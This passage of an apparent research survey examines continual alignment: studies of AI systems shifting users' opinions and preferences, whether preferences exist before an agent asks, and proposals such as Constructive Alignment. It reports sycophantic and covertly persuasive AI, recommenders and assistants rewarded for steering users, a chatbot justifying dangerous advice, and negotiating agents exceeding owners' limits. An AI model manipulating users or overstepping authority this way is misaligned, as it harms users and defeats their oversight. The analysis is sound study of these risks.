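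Random recommendations also moved users' tastes, but in the opposite direction from the other recommenders, so they were not a neutral stand-in for having no system. The researchers also designed the simulation so that a recommender would benefit from shifting people's tastes, which may not be true of every real feed.

In practice, a company can't observe users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a model of users on 7,500 records of past interactions and used it to predict the effects of each recommender. The predictions ranked the recommenders correctly but underestimated the harm from the one that simply planned ahead. Its predicted value, judged by users' original tastes, was 1.28, while its true value was −0.08.

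### Opinions, habits and preferences in real users

Studies of real people measure changes in opinions, habits and preferences, which are easy to confuse. An opinion is a view on a question, such as whether fast food is bad for you. A habit is something a person regularly does, and a preference is how she ranks her options. Alice might decide that burgers are healthier than she thought and still order salads. Or she might order burgers every Tuesday because the app suggests them, while still ranking salads higher.

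The evidence is strongest for opinions, although much of the change fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36–42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a steeper decline, from 12.9 percentage points right after the conversation to 1.9 when researchers contacted people again.

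Most such experiments ask people to discuss an issue, which isn't how an assistant would usually influence its user. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) compared open and covert persuasion on universal basic income. A single open conversation shifted people's views by 0.36 standard deviations. Eight weeks of covert persuasion would have changed the vote by an estimated 1 percentage point, with an uncertainty range that included zero. The choice of model and its instructions may partly explain the small effect.

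Moral judgements are closer to what people value. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people's judgements moved in the direction the chatbot argued for and still differed from the control condition two weeks later. But the experiment had only about 50 participants, and the difference at two weeks was barely statistically significant.

Evidence of changed habits is weaker. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites a four-week study of ChatGPT in which people who spent longer talking to it socialised less and depended on it more. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, so this doesn't show that the chatbot caused the difference. In the study of expert persuaders, neither the AI nor professional fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

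Two studies measured preferences directly. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or with another participant, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

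This is weaker evidence of a pull towards AI than it looks, because most people already seem to have wanted an AI. The group sizes imply that about 68% of the people assigned to an AI and about 62% of those assigned to a person had wanted an AI at the start. Talking to an AI therefore hardly changed the share who wanted one, while talking to a stranger reduced it by about 17 points. The results also don't show what people would have chosen without a conversation.

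Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. Participants' preferences for discussing personal matters shifted from people towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. The trial compared different ways of using ChatGPT and had no group that went without it.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied 1,364 people for three weeks. Some discussed personal problems with a sycophantic AI, which agreed with and supported whatever they said, and others discussed them with a neutral one. The sycophantic AI narrowed the gap between how inclined people were to seek advice from AI and from close friends and family by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Its users were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral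 group (5.51 points compared with 5.70). Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, so the sycophantic AI seems to have changed people's preferences without changing that habit.

The AI in that study kept no memory of earlier conversations, so it couldn't adapt to the preferences it was helping to change. An assistant built for continual alignment would adapt, and might have a larger effect. Part of the change could come from repeated use alone. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people felt closer to a chatbot and found it more useful over successive sessions, whether or not it was personalised.

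### Which influence is legitimate

The case for allowing influence is clearest in teaching and therapy. Carroll and colleagues note that changing people for the better may be the main reason to build a tutoring assistant or a therapy chatbot. Trying to leave someone's preferences alone can also do harm. In one of their examples, Charlie at first endorses his unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot trained on his initial preferences encourages those patterns, even though he would later have questioned them.

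There is some evidence that AI can change people in ways many would welcome. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that an experiment with 400 people moderately increased their intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one might be wrong. The effect was just as large two weeks later. But someone who thinks people should hold firm to their faith or politics might not call this an improvement.

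The opposing view is that developers can't reliably tell good influence from bad, so they should discourage any change they haven't identified as safe. Carroll and colleagues took this approach in their recommender study and accepted that it would penalise some harmless changes. Experiments by Williams and colleagues also support caution, because when their chatbot wrote out its reasoning before encouraging a vulnerable user to do something dangerous, it almost always justified the advice as good for that user. An agent's explanation of why its influence is beneficial is therefore poor evidence that it is.

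The person's own approval is better evidence, but it is weak if it comes after the change, since Bob would also approve of having become a conspiracy theorist. A request made beforehand is more convincing, and most therapy patients and many students would have made one. But people may not foresee the effects of what they ask for. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three styles of AI, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, often because it seemed to understand them best. Few of them could have known that it might make their friendships less satisfying.

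People care about how their preferences change as well as what they end up wanting. In January, Alice might welcome an assistant that taught her to enjoy vegetables but object to one that talked her out of worrying about her health, even though either could leave her content with her dinners. The model from Carroll and colleagues can't represent such a preference directly, because its reward functions don't score changes from one preference state to another. They suggest adding such scores, which would let a person say in advance which kinds of influence she accepts.

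Prior consent works less well for a pupil who can't yet see why algebra is worth learning. Parents and schools can decide for children, but an assistant for adults has no comparable authority. Even influence that everyone wants can go wrong if the agent's reward depends on the attitude it is changing. A tutor scored on how much pupils say they enjoy maths could raise its score by setting easier problems. A school could guard against that by testing pupils on problems the tutor didn't choose. It is harder to find an independent test for a therapy chatbot, because how the patient feels is much of what the treatment is meant to change.

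## The objection that preferences are taken as known beforehand

To test whether an agent can follow a changing preference, researchers usually write the preference themselves. To model a person who changes, they usually list the preferences she might have. One objection to continual alignment is that this skips the hardest part of the problem:

1. To adapt to a person's preferences, an agent needs a target at each moment.
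2. Proposals for continual alignment, and the tests of them, get that target from outside, from a designer or an experimenter.
3. People often have no settled preference before they interact with the agent.
4. The proposals therefore assume what they were supposed to find.

Suppose Alice's assistant asks whether she wants Thai or Italian food tonight, and she says Thai. According to the objection, she may have had no preference until the assistant asked. In that case, the assistant would have recorded her answer correctly, but it would be wrong to treat the answer as a report of something she already wanted.

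### Who makes the objection

Several recent papers make parts of this argument, mostly against alignment research in general. The closest is *Constructive Alignment*, in which Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that researchers implicitly assume preferences to be "stable, well-defined, and external to the system". Continual alignment drops only the first of these assumptions. A method can let Alice's preferences change every week and still treat them as well defined and independent of the agent.

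In their paper on multi-agent misalignment, Carichon and colleagues criticize research that treats alignment as a one-shot or one-directional process. Their statement that preferences are "not just inputs to be modeled" may sound like the same objection, but they don't accuse continual alignment of taking preferences as known. They also don't discuss UA², the proposal to align agents with people, surroundings and costs together. The 2024 paper by a Yang in their references is about perception in multi-agent systems and is not the UA² paper.

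Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) discuss UA² in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* and object to "a priori" alignment. By this they mean training a system on observed human behaviour before its release, whether or not anyone knew the preferences in advance. One of their worries is that the people who supply the data may not represent the people the system will serve. They support correcting systems with new observations after release, which is close to continual alignment.

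*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a more philosophical version of the objection. It argues that preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from their reasons and values. A reward function that gives salads +5 and burgers −10 represents what Alice preferred in January, but not the worry about her health that led to that preference.

Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, also argue that preferences emerge through interaction. In their example, a programmer relies on a coding assistant until it makes mistakes, then wants explanations and checks its work, and later relaxes again as it proves reliable. Yet the objective they propose is

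$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r^*(h_1, x_1, u_1, v_1) + \cdots + r^*(h_T, x_T, u_T, v_T)\right]$$

Here xₜ is the situation at step t, uₜ and vₜ are what the human and the AI do, hₜ is everything that happened earlier, and T is the last step. Because the score depends on this history, an explanation can score higher after a run of mistakes. But r*, the rule that turns histories into scores, stays fixed, and the formula doesn't specify where it comes from. So the paper argues against static preferences but still assumes a given target, although a more flexible one.

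### Three meanings of "known beforehand"

The objection could mean that the agent knows the preference in advance, that the designer or tester knows it, or only that the preference exists before the interaction.

The agent does not always know a person's preferences beforehand. Jeon and Van Roy represent a preference as a random variable to express the agent's uncertainty about it. The agent in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* can start with no notes about a new user, and the paper criticises earlier personalisation methods for needing a lot of data on each user before they work. Yang and colleagues likewise expect agents to infer what a request leaves unsaid.

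Designers know more than their agents do. In the earlier burger example, the designer had already decided that Alice put either health or pleasure first, how often she might change, and how each preference would show in her orders. The designer didn't know which preference applied, but that was all the assistant had to work out.

In *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) propose that robots should keep track of people's trust, comfort and expectations, which the robot can't see and which its own actions affect. The robot updates its beliefs about these by the same predict-and-correct method as Alice's assistant. However, the designer still supplies the reward function that scores each combination of task progress and state of mind. This function is "a fixed mapping known to the agent", so the model allows a person's satisfaction to change from moment to moment, but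 not the rule for scoring it. Tsoi and colleagues accept that nobody can fully write down what a person wants, and call their reward a simplification.

The assumption that a preference exists beforehand is harder to notice, because it is part of the observation rule p(oₜ | θₜ). This rule treats Alice's answer as evidence of her preference state, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature. If she makes up her mind while answering, the answer is poor evidence of any earlier ranking.

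Suppose she has no preference between Thai and Italian food and picks whichever the assistant mentions first, which is always Thai. The assistant begins by treating a preference for either as equally likely, and assumes that she names the food she prefers 90% of the time. After she has said "Thai" three times, it puts the probability that she prefers Thai at

$$\frac{0.9^3}{0.9^3 + 0.1^3} \approx 0.999$$

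The assistant is almost certain of a preference that doesn't exist. Its designer could add the possibility that the user just takes the first option. If all three possibilities start out equally likely, the probability that she has no preference is 58% after the same three answers, and it rises to 93% if the assistant then mentions Italian first and she says "Italian". A hidden-state model can therefore represent the absence of a preference, but only if the designer thinks to include it. The assistant also has to vary its questions, because if it always mentions Thai first, it can't clearly distinguish a liking for Thai from a habit of taking the first option.

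### What each proposal needs in advance

The table lists what someone has to supply before each kind of proposal or test can work.

| Proposal or test | What someone supplies in advance | What the agent still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Unified alignment, as tested by Yang and colleagues | A hidden profile for each user, and a reward that scores purchases against it | Which product attributes the user cares about |
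| Sequential retraining | Comparisons that people have labelled, sorted by task or period | How to fit the new labels without losing earlier behaviour |
| Hidden-state inference | A set of possible preferences, rules for how they change and how they affect behaviour, and a starting belief | Which preference the person has now |
| Tests with evolving intentions | The user's final request and its correct answer | Which of the user's statements still apply |
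| Dynamic-reward model of Carroll and colleagues | A family of reward functions, and a rule for how the agent's actions move a person from one to another | Nothing about the person's preferences, because the analysis assumes full knowledge of them |

These assumptions aren't equally serious. Carroll and colleagues conclude that it is hard to choose between a person's successive preferences, and that conclusion would be no weaker if the preferences were unknown.

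The objection applies more strongly to sequential retraining. Wang and colleagues describe continual preference alignment as a way for models to adapt to emerging preferences, but training starts only after people have labelled the data. A labeller with no preference still has to pick one of the two responses, and her label looks the same as one from a labeller who has a preference.

The tests have a different limitation. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Tack and colleagues included a user who hadn't decided what she wanted.

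### Evidence that people construct preferences

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people may choose gamble A over gamble B, yet put a higher price on B when they value each one separately. Typically, A offers a good chance of a small prize and B a small chance of a large one. An agent would infer that people prefer A if it learned from their choices, but B if it learned from their prices. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no complete ranking of their preferences and instead construct a preference when someone asks, using whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment.

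In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this research to the ratings that developers use to train language models. They distinguish constructed preferences from non-attitudes, which are answers people give despite having no opinion. Only a constructed preference contains any information about what a person values, because it draws on considerations that matter to her. They cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which some people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

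Ghafouri and colleagues then examined two sets of ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, people rated chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms they rated how harmful requests were. The researchers paired ratings that the same person had given to the same or similar material, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found that 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs. This fits with the overall figure of 20% only if the raters who contributed many pairs were much more consistent than most.

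In 44 cases from PRISM, the same person gave clearly different scores to identical exchanges. One rater scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as a reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

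Those counts don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected only inconsistent ratings. They also separated the two categories mainly by subject matter, so a large swing in the rating of a greeting counted as a non-attitude by definition. A model that hasn't learned how people like to be greeted probably does little harm as a result.

The PluriHarms ratings are more relevant to safety. On three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent in meaning, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request in different words. But in 71% of cases the two ratings differed by no more than 15 points, so most judgements changed little with the wording.

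Inconsistent raters also tended to judge requests less harmful, perhaps partly because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unclear whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model.

People's answers can also depend on what they think the answers are for. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports earlier findings that people who believe they are training a system sometimes override their own judgement to teach it the norms they want it to have. Their ratings then reflect how they want the system to behave, which may differ from which of the two responses they prefer.

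Asking can also change what people want later. In experiments on choice blindness, researchers secretly replace the option a person chose with one she rejected. People often don't notice, and they give reasons for choosing the option they had rejected. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) cites studies in which swapping people's choices between faces affected their later choices, and secretly reversing their answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. If Alice's assistant misheard "Italian" as "Thai" and she didn't notice, she might find reasons for having wanted Thai and ask for it next week.

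In the research that Kanwal and Tran review, making a choice changes people's preferences most often when those preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with. For example, if Alice's assistant records her allergy wrongly, the mistake is unlikely to make her fond of peanuts.

### Repeated moral judgements

Moral judgements are a harder test, because people usually take them more seriously than chatbot ratings. Boerstler and colleagues (2024) asked people to repeat decisions about which patient should receive a kidney, but each of their studies had fewer than 50 participants. The larger study by Keswani and colleagues found that people changed their answers 6–20% of the time.

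The six repeated choices varied in difficulty by design. Each was between two patients described by eight facts, including the years of life a transplant would add, the time spent waiting and the number of dependent children. In the two easiest choices, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two hardest, the facts split four against four. Answers were most stable in the easiest choices, and people who took longer to decide tended to give less stable answers.

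Participants saw each repeated choice six to ten times. Someone who tossed a coin every time would depart from their own most common answer in about 34–38% of cases, compared with the 6–20% observed. Most participants were therefore much steadier than chance, and very few can have had no view at all. Participants whose answers and apparent way of deciding both shifted a lot were still harder to predict, and models trained on their choices had error rates 5–16% higher than for stable participants.

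The participants could still have had moral preferences despite these results. They may have cared consistently about both waiting time and years of life without having a settled view of how to weigh one against the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for this, since they think that some values can't be measured on a common scale and that a person's ranking may be incomplete. But an agent that has to choose a patient needs the missing part of the ranking.

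### Selling a camera

The study by Goyal and colleagues shows how this can come up in ordinary tasks. Ten people imagined an agent selling a used camera for them. The researchers gave simulated buyers and sellers rules about prices, shipping and safety, and ran more than 30 negotiations. They identified six common types of failure. In one, the seller's agent accepted a price just below its owner's limit. In others, it agreed to an unauthorised phone call or accepted the buyer's offer to bring in a professional negotiator.

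Each participant read one transcript of each kind and thought aloud about what the agent should have done. They reacted differently to the same behaviour. One thought selling below the limit broke the rules and was unacceptable, while another was satisfied because negotiations are flexible. One participant, who hates phone calls, was glad the agent had taken the call but would have liked it to ask first.

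The participants found such situations hard to foresee, so they wanted the agent to propose limits and default settings that they could adjust. These suggestions would help them but would also become part of how they decided what they wanted.

The study is good evidence that people can't write down all their preferences before an agent starts work, but weaker evidence that those preferences didn't exist. The participant who hated phone calls presumably hated them before reading the transcript, and only the question of what an agent should do about them was new. All ten participants also worked for an American technology company, and none had money at stake.

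### Experiences nobody can value in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some preferences are unavailable before a transformative experience, which teaches a person something she could learn only by having the experience and also changes what she cares about. Paul's main example is having a first child. A woman without children can read about parenthood and watch her friends raise children, but according to Paul she can't know what it would be like for her, and becoming a parent may change the values she would use to judge it.

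Asking her more questions wouldn't solve this. If her assistant asked how much she would value life as a parent, she could only guess, because the person she would become as a parent is the one who could answer from experience.

Pettigrew replies that someone deciding whether to become a parent can treat her own future utilities as uncertain. She could assign probabilities to how much she would value parenthood based on how satisfied similar parents turned out to be. An agent could do the same with data on a population. Paul doubts that this is enough, because a person who decides purely on statistics about others has set aside her own point of view. Paul suggests that she instead ask whether she wants to discover what that life is like and who she would become.

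An agent could support either way of deciding, but neither gives it a settled preference about parenthood to infer. Few of the decisions people currently hand to an assistant are like this, though, because people usually know what the options are like, as Alice knows what a burger tastes like.

### Replies to the objection

One reply is that an agent can start with a belief about preferences without knowing them. Korbak describes alignment as a continual process of updating on new evidence, because nobody ever has complete information about human preferences. An agent that thinks Alice is equally likely to prefer health or pleasure hasn't assumed which one she prefers. This answers the objection that the agent already knows her preference, but it doesn't help if her actual preference isn't among the possibilities the agent considers.

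Another reply is that every inference needs assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't reveal a reward function, so every method has to assume something in advance. Rodemann and colleagues similarly argue that making no assumptions about the population is the strongest assumption of all, because it treats the sample as sufficient. If this is right, critics have to show that a particular assumption is wrong, or that the agent couldn't discover it was wrong, and not merely that a method has assumptions. If Alice becomes a vegetarian, an agent using the two-preference model of her couldn't discover that the model was wrong, while an agent whose model reserved some probability for "none of these" could at least detect a problem.

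Some researchers would treat inconsistent answers as noise and add more detail to the noise model. Ghafouri and colleagues consider this the best defence of current practice, but doubt that it is enough. Suppose a rater picks response A over response B in 75% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model then gives A a lead of ln 3, or about 1.1 points. At least three kinds of rater could produce this figure:

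- One mildly prefers A, and training a model on her answers is reasonable.
- Another always picks A under three wordings of the question and always picks B under a fourth.
- A third has no preference and picks whichever response comes first, which happened to be A three-quarters of the time.

A better noise model could separate these raters if the data recorded the wording and order of every question and included enough repeated questions. Ghafouri and colleagues note that most widely used datasets lack such repeats. They suggest repeating at least a small share of the questions, which would cost much less than repeating them all.

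Experimenters have a good reason to write down a user's preference beforehand, since they need a correct answer to score the agent against, and they don't reveal it to the agent. But they could also write a simulated user who has no preference on some matter, whose answers depend on how a question is worded, and who settles on a view only after trying a few options. They could then score the agent on whether it noticed that she was undecided and avoided pushing her either way. The tests described earlier reward finding the right answer, so an agent that always invents a preference for its user would lose no points for doing so.

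Finally, many preferences are stable. Ghafouri and colleagues list consistency over time and across different wordings, predicting what the person does, and fitting with her related attitudes as signs of a genuine preference. Alice's wish to avoid peanuts would show all of these signs. Kanwal and Tran emphasise how much people's preferences change, but they also report that abstract values such as security and benevolence are relatively persistent. A person can therefore have a lasting concern for her health without having a view on how much pleasure to give up for it on a particular evening.

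### Which premises survive

The claim that an agent needs a target at each moment is true of the methods in the table, which all score options against one. But an agent can do a lot with an incomplete target. Alice's assistant could avoid peanuts, stay within her budget and let her pick the restaurant. If she doesn't care whether dinner is Thai or Italian, the assistant can choose either without harming her, even if it wrongly believes she prefers Thai. A missing preference causes trouble mainly when the options differ in ways that matter to her, as when choosing a medical treatment or a career.

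The claim that the target comes from outside is correct for the tests and for labelled training data. It is only partly correct for methods that infer hidden preferences, because their designers specify the possible preferences but the agent has to infer which one is correct.

Studies provide good evidence that people often have no settled preference about unfamiliar situations, close moral trade-offs and vague criteria such as "helpful". The same studies show that many preferences are stable in other cases, so they don't justify assuming that the agent's question created the preference every time.

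The conclusion is therefore too strong. An agent that learns from Alice's corrections finds out things that neither it nor its designer knew. But most of these methods do assume that there is an answer to find, and that it doesn't depend on how the agent looks for it.

A defender might say that even a preference Alice makes up on the spot has causes in her, so a detailed enough model of her preference state could predict it. Suppose such a model correctly predicts that she would say yes to "Do you fancy a burger?" and no to "Do you want to break your diet tonight?" The two answers would lead to different dinners. To choose between them, the assistant needs a reason to treat one question as the better way of asking her, which the model's accuracy doesn't provide.

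## Proposals that do not start from a given preference

If asking Alice a question can create the preference it was meant to reveal, her assistant needs another guide for its behavior. Four recent proposals offer one. Constructive Alignment limits how an agent may change a person. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* would have the agent follow norms for an assistant's role. Adaptive alignment prepares several policies and switches between them according to the user's reactions. In SPEAR, the user and the agent work out together what the user wants. None of the four papers reports an experiment on its own proposal.

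### Limits on how an agent may change a person

Kanwal and Tran presented Constructive Alignment at a workshop in January 2026. Its three axioms are that preferences have layers, that they change, and that people construct them through interaction. The layers are short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of someone's identity, and abstract values. On the same evening, Alice may want a burger, aim for better blood test results, think of herself as someone who keeps her resolutions, and value security.

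Their model is close to the dynamic-reward model, but it also includes what the person believes:

$$(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim P(\,\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)$$

Here x is the state of the world and θ is Alice's preference state, including all its layers. The letter b now stands for Alice's belief about the world, not the assistant's belief about Alice. All three develop together, and the agent or its makers can influence them through the agent's action a, such as ordering a burger, and the interaction structure m, which covers how the system presents information, frames options and asks questions. "Do you fancy a burger?" and "Do you want to break your diet tonight?" are different values of m, so in this model the wording of a question can affect Alice's next preference.

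Kanwal and Tran separate a from m because a learned policy determines a, while designers and institutions determine m. The separation would help to show who is responsible for a change in Alice. But the two are hard to separate for an assistant built on a language model, because the model writes its own questions.

The agent's goal is to increase R*(τ), the person's true experienced well-being over a whole history τ. Well-being here includes objective flourishing and the satisfaction of preferences. The agent can't observe R*, so it uses an estimate based on behaviour, feedback and language. Five constraints, which Kanwal and Tran call meta-preferences, limit the policies the agent may use to increase that estimate.

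| Constraint | What it limits | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the layers of a person's preferences | The layers, a measure of conflict and a tolerance |
| Reflective endorsement | The person's dissatisfaction when looking back from the end | A way to find out that judgement, and a tolerance |
| Bounded influence | How far preferences move from where a baseline policy would have left them | The baseline, a measure of distance and two limits |
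| Epistemic integrity | Factual error in beliefs that shape preferences | The relevant beliefs and a standard of evidence |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Loss of future options while the agent is unsure what the person wants | A measure of options; the paper gives no formula |

The formula for inner coherence adds up the conflict between layers at every step:

$$D_0 + \gamma D_1 + \gamma^2 D_2 + \cdots + \gamma^T D_T \le \varepsilon$$

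Dₜ measures the conflict between the layers at step t, given the state of the world and Alice's beliefs about it. The discount γ can give distant conflict less weight, and ε is the total conflict the designer will tolerate. Kanwal and Tran suggest, as one measure of this conflict, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the choices each layer would lead to. Suppose Alice would pick the burger 90% of the time based on her short-term wants alone and 10% of the time based on her values alone. The divergence is then about 0.53 bits. With no discount, a tolerance of 10 bits allows at most 18 such evenings.

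Nothing in the model justifies a tolerance of 10. The sum also includes conflict that Alice would have felt without an assistant, so if she was already torn about food, every policy might fail. The measure is also symmetric, so the assistant could bring the divergence to zero either by helping her to want salads or by wearing down her concern for her health until both layers picked the burger. Kanwal and Tran clearly intend the first, since they write about bringing practical choices into line with deeper commitments.

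### Whether the constraints prevent manipulation

Reflective endorsement depends on the judgement of the person's final self:

$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau) = D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

D_refl is high if the person, judging from the final preference state θ_T, would have preferred some readily available alternative to what happened. This has the same weakness as final reward. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he is glad that the system showed him conspiracy theories, so D_refl is low. It might be high if the system had only half convinced him, because he might then have regrets.

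The other constraints therefore have to stop Bob's conversion, and epistemic integrity probably would, because it requires that the expected error in the beliefs behind a person's preferences does not grow, and the theories Bob adopts are false. The case where the assistant soothes Alice's worries until she eats badly and is content is harder. Suppose it tells her nothing false, and she still knows the risks but no longer worries about them. Her beliefs are as accurate as before, her layers agree, and she endorses the result. Empowerment matters mainly when the agent is unsure what she wants, and her wishes are now clear. A good estimate of R* would count the damage to her health, but the assistant bases its estimate largely on what she does and says, and she seems happy.

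That leaves bounded influence, which compares her expected preference state under the agent's policy π with the one under a baseline policy π₀:

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right)$$

This distance has to stay below a limit at every step, and its sum over all steps within a budget. Tight limits would prevent the soothing. But a lasting change adds to the sum at every step. If Alice moves one unit from the baseline and stays there, she uses up a budget of 50 after 50 steps, even if she wanted the change and is better for it. Kanwal and Tran describe the limit at each step as a limit on the speed of change, but it limits distance. It allows a sudden shift up to the limit and forbids a slow one that goes further. The formula also compares averages, so it would miss a policy that was equally likely to push her far in either direction.

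The baseline can be something other than inaction. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing a teaching system with a human tutor, which would leave room for pupils to change. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention doesn't suit someone whose preferences are already developing through addiction or discrimination. Choosing a baseline therefore means deciding which influences are legitimate, a question the constraints were supposed to help answer.

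Kanwal and Tran list the layers, measures, tolerances and baseline as unsettled, call their five constraints one possible set, and say that alignment is underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements. They have replaced a given preference with an unknown well-being and a list of limits. The limits are useful because a developer has to state them, which lets other people object. But in their model, R* is still a target that exists independently of the agent's estimate, and behaviour alone can't reveal it, just as it can't reveal a reward function.

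### Norms for an assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues change the alignment target. They object to learning a reward function for an assistant that works across many parts of someone's life for a long time, though not for a narrow task such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost.

Making the reward depend on context doesn't solve the problem. If c is the current context, such as the user's latest instruction, an agent that cares about its total reward maximises

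$$U = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t, c_t)$$

Suppose Alice's assistant earns 8 points for fulfilling a request for a burger and 5 for a salad. It then gains 3 points each evening it gets her to ask for a burger instead of a salad. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest an agent that does not rank histories with different sequences of instructions against each other, so it has no reason to prefer one sequence to another. They say it is unclear how to build such an agent at scale.

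One proposal is that an assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant rather than start from a given preference. It would admit that it is unsure what a person wants. When a choice is hard because the options are good in different ways, it would help the person decide without pretending to know which is best. It would respect the values behind a request, sometimes above the request itself, and let those values develop without manipulating them. It would also consider other people and refuse to harm them.

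They argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this. Raters usually judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would personally enjoy it, so their ratings are evidence about a standard. This answers part of the objection about constructed preferences, because a rater can apply a standard without having a prior preference. But applying a standard doesn't make ratings stable. The PluriHarms ratings were judgements of this kind, and they were often inconsistent.

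The ideal of a good assistant doesn't determine whether to order the burger either, because respect for Alice's values might favour refusing and respect for her autonomy might favour ordering it. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues more generally that the norms of a role, like a person's values, can conflict with no common measure to weigh them by.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the people an AI system affects should negotiate its norms. For example, most users might enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, but a fair agreement could give the copyright holders a veto. Negotiating a limited set of norms also seems easier than comparing everyone's preferences on one scale. Where people haven't negotiated, the system could follow the norms they would have agreed on, but to predict those norms it would have to know a good deal about what each party wants. It would therefore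 still need preferences as evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this. They want to keep preferences as proxies for values, and they say an assistant still has to learn what each user prefers.

Negotiation also helps least where continual alignment is hardest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think little is lost if people who disagree each run their own AI system, as long as the systems do little harm to others. Alice's dinner affects almost nobody else, so a sensible agreement would mostly leave the choice to her. Her assistant would then again have to decide which of her changing wishes to follow.

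### When the norms change

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems that adapt as norms and institutions evolve. But an agent that sees people breaking a norm has to work out whether the norm has changed or people are just ignoring it, much as it has to tell a change in Alice's preferences from a lapse.

Experimental evidence on agents and norms is limited. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents passively learn existing norms and then comply with them. The paper notes that people also decide when a norm applies, adapt it to new situations and agree on new ones. In *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (2020), simulated vehicles at a crossroads took about 25,000 time steps to settle on a norm that east–west traffic stops when there is a conflict. After the experimenters reversed the traffic pattern, the vehicles needed only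 about 6,000 steps to adopt the opposite norm. The faster adaptation is encouraging, but the experiment changed the traffic rather than what anyone valued.

Renegotiating a norm among people takes a long time. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems approximate the agreement people would reach, using methods that take fewer resources and matching the effort to the situation. This could make frequent updates practical, though a poor approximation might be mistaken for an agreement people would have made.

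An AI system could also help entrench the norm it follows. If millions of assistants refused burgers to anyone who had ever asked for a ban, people might come to expect refusals, and a later survey would then find public support for the norm. Negotiated norms therefore need an expiry date or a way to reopen them, and somebody has to decide who may reopen them.

### Several policies in place of one

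*Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) proposes using multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on separate objectives, such as cleaning a room and not disturbing people. Ordinary training would combine these into one score. The agent learns a set of policies, each the best for a different balance of the objectives, and chooses among them afterwards.

Suppose Alice's assistant has learned three policies, scored from 0 to 10 on health and enjoyment. The last three columns give each policy's weighted total.

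| Policy | Health | Enjoyment | Health weighted 70% | Equal weights | Health weighted 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly salads | 9 | 2 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| A mixture | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Mostly burgers | 2 | 9 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 6.9 |

As Alice comes to care more about enjoyment, the assistant switches to policies further down the table. It doesn't need retraining, and because the policies themselves never change, adopting one can't make it forget another. If she resumes her diet, the assistant can switch back to the old policy.

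To save the user from giving explicit feedback, the agent reads her reaction, such as a facial expression or a sigh. Harland and colleagues give an example of a formula that turns this reaction into a change in the weight of each objective i:

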